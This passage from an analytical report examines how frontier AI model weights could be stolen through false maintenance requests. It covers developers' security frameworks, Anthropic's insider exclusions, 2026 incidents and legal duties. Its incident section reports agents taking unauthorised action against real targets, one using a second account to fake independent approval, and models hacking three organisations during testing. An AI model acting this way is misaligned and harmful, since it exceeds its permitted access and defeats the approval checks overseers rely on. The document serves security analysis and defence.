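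Output verification would lengthen those times, but they would still shrink as the service produced more output. If a thief could use 0.5% of the output undetected, taking 2 terabytes would require 400 days at 1 terabyte of output a day and 200 days at 2 terabytes a day.

Companies can also make the legitimate output smaller, by removing the model's reasoning from its answers and sending out summaries of results instead of raw data. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, had a model rewrite answers concisely and then compressed them, which reduced them to about 3% of their original size. At that ratio, a terabyte of daily text would shrink to 30 gigabytes, and stealing 2 terabytes under a daily cap of that size would take about 67 days. The user would receive a shorter answer in different words, and the company would use extra computing power on every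 reply.

The same paper tests a more extreme method, in which a small model outside the protected environment drafts an answer, then revises it after asking a large model inside ten yes-or-no questions, so only ten bits have to leave. On problems that the small model had got wrong and a larger one had solved, this corrected 23% to 72% of the answers on easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on harder ones. Much of the gain came from having the small model revise its answer. On one set of school mathematics problems, it corrected 23% with the large model's help and 19% when it answered its own questions. On a harder set, it corrected more by answering its own questions. The method is therefore not yet a substitute for sending full answers.

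A developer with a busy public service will probably have to accept a fairly high cap on the data that service sends out. It can set a much lower cap for its backups, which serve no customers and need to send out almost nothing between planned transfers.

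## What AI companies disclose and what the law requires

Outsiders rely mostly on AI developers' own accounts of how they protect model weights. Anthropic has probably published the most detail, including a list of attackers it does not claim to stop. Other developers have described their security more briefly, and none appears to have published how often its staff or AI agents comply with false maintenance requests.

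### What the leading developers have published

OpenAI described the security of its research systems in 2024, and its 2025 Preparedness Framework sets out its approach to dangerous capabilities. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework also deal with weight theft. The table compares these documents with Anthropic's from 2026. The other companies may have changed their defences since publishing theirs.

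| Developer | Stated aim | Measures described |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Stop most attackers who do not work for a state | Ten controls, including two-party control and egress limits |
| OpenAI | Strengthen security as models become more capable | Approval by several people for access to stored weights, and outgoing traffic only to listed destinations |
| Google DeepMind | Match RAND's SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on what the model can do | Mostly overall levels, few individual controls |
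| Meta | Prevent the theft of models it classes as high-risk | Access for a core research team only |
| xAI | Prevent theft by a motivated attacker without state backing | Few details |

OpenAI's two measures are the most relevant to a false migration request, because they could stop a transfer even after one employee has been deceived. The research systems OpenAI described are built on Microsoft's Azure cloud, so their security also depends on Microsoft's staff.

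Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends security levels that are easy to compare with RAND's scale. The lowest, SL2, is for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, while SL3 and SL4 are for models that could speed up or automate AI research. RAND did not design SL2 to withstand insiders, so a company could meet the SL2 recommendation and still let one deceived administrator release the weights.

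Several leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, have released the weights of many of their strongest models for anyone to download, so nobody needs to steal those weights. These companies also hold unreleased models and checkpoints, but they appear to have published no comparable statement of which attackers their defences should stop.

### Which thieves Anthropic's protections cover

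Anthropic applies protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) to its more capable models. In February 2026 the ASL-3 models included Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 had only the baseline protections.

When Anthropic introduced ASL-3 in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded state programmes that target the company specifically and about ten other groups with comparable resources and the ability to develop new kinds of attack.

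The ASL-3 standard aimed to reduce the risk from basic insiders, who have no access, even temporary, to systems that process model weights. It excluded sophisticated insiders, who have such access or can request it, and state-compromised insiders, presumably people whom a state has recruited or coerced.

Anthropic widened the exclusion on 14 May 2025, the same month it brought ASL-3 into use. Earlier versions had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the company's history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

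An employee who falls for a false maintenance request does not fit neatly into these categories. A storage administrator with lasting access to the weights counts as a "sophisticated" insider, even if they are honest or naive. If a criminal group tricks the administrator into copying a checkpoint, the attack is in scope based on who the attacker is, because ASL-3 covers criminal groups, but out of scope based on whose access the attacker used.

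The first reading makes more sense, since a company can hardly claim to stop criminals if it excludes every theft in which they deceive somebody with access. But the standard does not state which reading applies, and the question matters a great deal for maintenance pretexts. Basic insiders have no access to the weights, so almost everyone a false migration request would target is in the excluded group. If a state agency is behind a targeted deception, the theft is out of scope on either reading.

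### What changed in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update yet. The old policy specified the security measures required at each capability level, and Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not keep risk acceptably low. The company came to see its fixed lists of controls as too rigid, and it now describes its current protections in regular risk reports.

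Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covers criminals, hacktivists, corporate spies and "unsophisticated insiders". It still excludes sophisticated insiders, whom it defines as before. According to rud.is, the August report keeps this scope and acknowledges that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, can yet stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable states.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, it recommends industry-wide security roughly equal to RAND's SL4. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to such models.

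The gap is similar for models that could automate AI research. The policy recommends that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive, should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe, a standard that would cover the excluded insiders. But Anthropic has not promised to meet it unilaterally. Its plans for that stage include ambitious security research and close monitoring of its internal AI development.

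Anthropic's reason is that the overall risk depends on every developer, so if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It has promised to follow the recommendations in a few situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

This argument is stronger for pausing than for protecting weights. A company that separates its encryption keys or requires a second approver does not have to stop training, and it benefits from the protection whatever its competitors do. Stricter measures such as isolated networks, however, slow research and could put the company behind. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the new policy leaves almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, since Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then itself decides whether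 the argument is good.

Anthropic's safety roadmap contains more specific goals, which the company calls public targets, not hard commitments. It aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. In October 2026 it added goals for the physical security of data centres and for the underlying computing platform, because it is building more of its own data centres. These sites may reduce its dependence on cloud providers, but they will need their own technicians, suppliers and repair visits.

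### The dispute over cloud partners' staff

Anthropic's models run in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also develop AI models. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that this arrangement probably breached Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

The argument starts from Anthropic's promise to protect the weights against corporate espionage teams. If a senior executive at one of the cloud companies ordered such a team to steal them, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines that run Claude. Data in a machine's memory is extremely difficult to protect from someone with that much access. Anthropic had published a paper on how to protect it, but Habryka noted that most of the paper's measures were not yet standard in data centres.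 On this argument, the cloud companies could take the weights, though at great risk to their business and reputation, so Anthropic had not met its promise.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions, but that he could not discuss particular partners. He later told Habryka that the May 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders dealt with the concern. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, made the same point publicly and doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners.

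Karnofsky and Habryka then disagreed about who counts as an insider. Karnofsky cited a definition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which he thought supported including people outside the company who have authorised access. Habryka said he had asked between 5 and 15 people, many with some background in security, and that they did not read the word that way. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading would raise the number of sophisticated insiders from perhaps 50–100 to 2,000–3,000.

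Karnofsky did not think thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights. Habryka answered that the policy's definition refers to access to *systems that process* weights. A data-centre manager may be able to reach those machines without permission to copy anything from them.

Habryka has the better case on the wording. The 2025 standard attaches its definition of insiders to the phrase "internal employees" and deals with partners separately, under third-party environments. The two were closer on the size of the risk than the post's title suggests. Habryka estimated about a 6% chance that one of the three companies would think such a theft worth attempting within a year, and did not consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless.

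Karnofsky said he would argue for clearer wording in the next version. The February 2026 report still lists corporate espionage among the threats it covers, and its definition of sophisticated insiders does not specify whether partners' staff count. No public evidence shows whether a cloud provider's employee could copy the weights. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including access approval, audit logs and protection against insider threats, but has not published evidence of how well each partner applies them.

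Habryka was concerned with deliberate theft on an executive's orders. An attacker who sends a false repair request doesn't need such an order, because the technician thinks the work is genuine. If cloud technicians count as sophisticated insiders, Anthropic's stated scope may leave out some of the people an attacker would be most likely to deceive.

### Incidents at AI developers in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 exposed weaknesses in developers' access controls and oversight of suppliers. No one reported stolen weights in any of the cases below.

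In April, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key, a credential that lets software use a model. According to rud.is's account of the August report, the key gave them access to several models, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors did not reach any weights or customer data, and the account mentions no deception.

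Ninety minutes is a fast response, but the two weeks before it would matter more in a theft of weights. A thief with two weeks to copy a 2-terabyte model would succeed unless an egress limit held the rate below about 1.7 megabytes per second.

Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* explains how outsiders guessed where the model was located. They had learned how Anthropic organised its files and named earlier models through a breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. Hackers had entered Mercor through a compromised open-source tool. The Mythos access may be the same incident as the one involving the contractors, since both concerned Mythos and a data supplier, but the two accounts describe the method differently. Neither reports stolen weights or a deceived employee.

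Such a leak could still help with deception later, even if it comes from a supplier that never handles the weights. A false maintenance request looks much more like the work of a colleague when it uses the company's real file names and naming conventions.

Anthropic also exposed internal material by mistake. The Spokesman-Review reports that the company released about 1,900 files, containing 512,000 lines of code, from its coding tool Claude Code. Anthropic attributed the release to human error in packaging. The files were source code, not weights, and their release did not require an outsider to deceive staff. Days earlier, Fortune had reported that thousands of the company's internal files, including a draft announcement of Mythos, were on a publicly accessible system.

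In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times using models that had internet access and lacked their usual safeguards. In ten runs, models took unauthorised action against real targets. In the most serious case, rud.is reports, an agent proposed a malicious change to an open-source project and used a second account to make it look as though somebody else had approved it. The agent was not trying to obtain weights, but its method would defeat any rule that requires approval from two accounts without checking that they belong to different people. A company must verify that each approval comes from a different person.

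Developers sometimes find such problems late. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered those three intrusions by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. The company began the review only after similar events at OpenAI, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In its April report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged errors in its processes, including those for security. It did not think the errors posed significant risks at the time, but said this standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

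### Legal duties

Three laws deal directly with the security of frontier models. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 already impose duties on developers, while New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The table gives the dates and duties set when lawmakers adopted each law or, for the RAISE Act, agreed its amendments.

| Law | Duty to protect weights | Deadline for reporting incidents | Start |
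|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; five days for weight theft under the Code of Practice | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
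| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a similar framework | 72 hours | January 2027 |

The voluntary Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 lists security controls that the AI Act itself does not. A company that signs the Code must state which attackers its security should stop, and these must include insiders. The Code also calls for encryption, a register of every device and location that holds the weights, regular reviews of access, and background checks on employees and contractors who could reach unreleased weights.

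These measures would make a false migration request harder to carry out. The Code's specific advice on social engineering is weaker because it concentrates on filtering suspicious emails, which does not stop an attacker who telephones, poses as a visiting technician or files a ticket from a colleague's hijacked account.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. Companies that do not sign must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that they do. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, shows what a document based mainly on the safety and security chapter might look like. METR cautions that its example may not fully follow the Code.

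SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". This wording covers a deceived employee more clearly than Anthropic's categories do. An administrator who copies the weights to a thief's server because of a false ticket is an internal party making an unauthorised transfer, even if the administrator believed the ticket was genuine. Each developer chooses its own controls, but California can fine it up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow its own framework.

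California's duty to report critical safety incidents covers unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft, only if it results in death or bodily injury. A thief who copies a frontier model and keeps the theft secret may cause no injury for months, or none that anyone can trace to it. The developer would then have no duty to report the theft under that part of the law.

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed a broader rule for future legislation, which would count any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if no one was injured. This would give the authorities a chance to warn other developers while the same attackers were still active.

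New York's legislature originally defined the theft of weights as a safety incident if it was evidence of an increased risk of serious harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law. Developers therefore need to check whether the amended definition requires them to report a theft that has injured nobody. The act also creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which investigated the calls to Twitter's staff.

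A federal executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws of this kind in court, so the duties in California and New York depend partly on how any challenges end.

None of the three laws specifically requires a second approver for copying weights, a call-back or an egress limit. Regulators may receive incident reports in confidence, so even a developer that reports a theft on time may not have to tell the public.

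### What outsiders can check

Anyone can compare versions of the published policies, which is how critics noticed the wider exclusion of insiders. Anthropic promises to disclose each redaction in its public risk reports and to try to explain it briefly. Readers can therefore tell that text about weight security is missing, but not how serious the omission is.

Security certificates provide some independent evidence. In 2025 Anthropic listed several, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, which require outside auditors to examine a company's general security. It also reported that outside auditors had suggested important improvements to its first design for ASL-3. These audits may well cover access controls, but the public cannot learn from a certificate whether an approver would recognise a false migration request.

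Outside review of the risk reports is still limited. Anthropic requires a full review only when a report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that matters to the overall level of risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review at other times, but according to Mowshowitz it had not done so for the August report. About once a year, another outside firm checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the protections work.

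METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticised the evidence in one section of the February report, though that section does not concern weight theft. According to rud.is, a METR employee also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic had fixed only some of them by August. The public would probably not have learned about them without an outside tester.

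Anthropic has since committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company and plans to publish a proposal on how governments could support such access. Embedded evaluators could watch a real migration or count the exemptions, but only if the company lets them examine weight security as well as the models' behaviour.

Anthropic also had Claude Mythos 5 check a draft of the August report against internal messages, documents and code. The Next Web reports that the check took 24 minutes and that the output began with a note about the model's conflict of interest. The check may have caught mistakes, but it was not an outside review, because Anthropic trained the model and chose what it could read.

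Employees are better placed to notice false statements. Anthropic gives its complete risk reports to at least 200 employees, lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously, and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns. These measures help only if the employees who see the complete reports also know how the company actually handles its weights.

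In a letter from his office, US Representative Greg Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not fully answered questions about its models' intrusions during testing. He wanted to know which events the company had disclosed to any government body and which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach. The second question also matters for weight theft, because an agent that can reach the systems that store the weights could act on a false maintenance request there.

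AI companies do not publish the most useful facts about false maintenance requests. Outsiders do not know how many people at each developer and its suppliers can copy the weights, how many exemptions from two-party control exist, or how often the second approver checks a request independently. To measure these checks, an outside auditor could send approvers harmless false requests during a real migration. The company could then publish the share approved without revealing the wording of the requests or the design of its systems.
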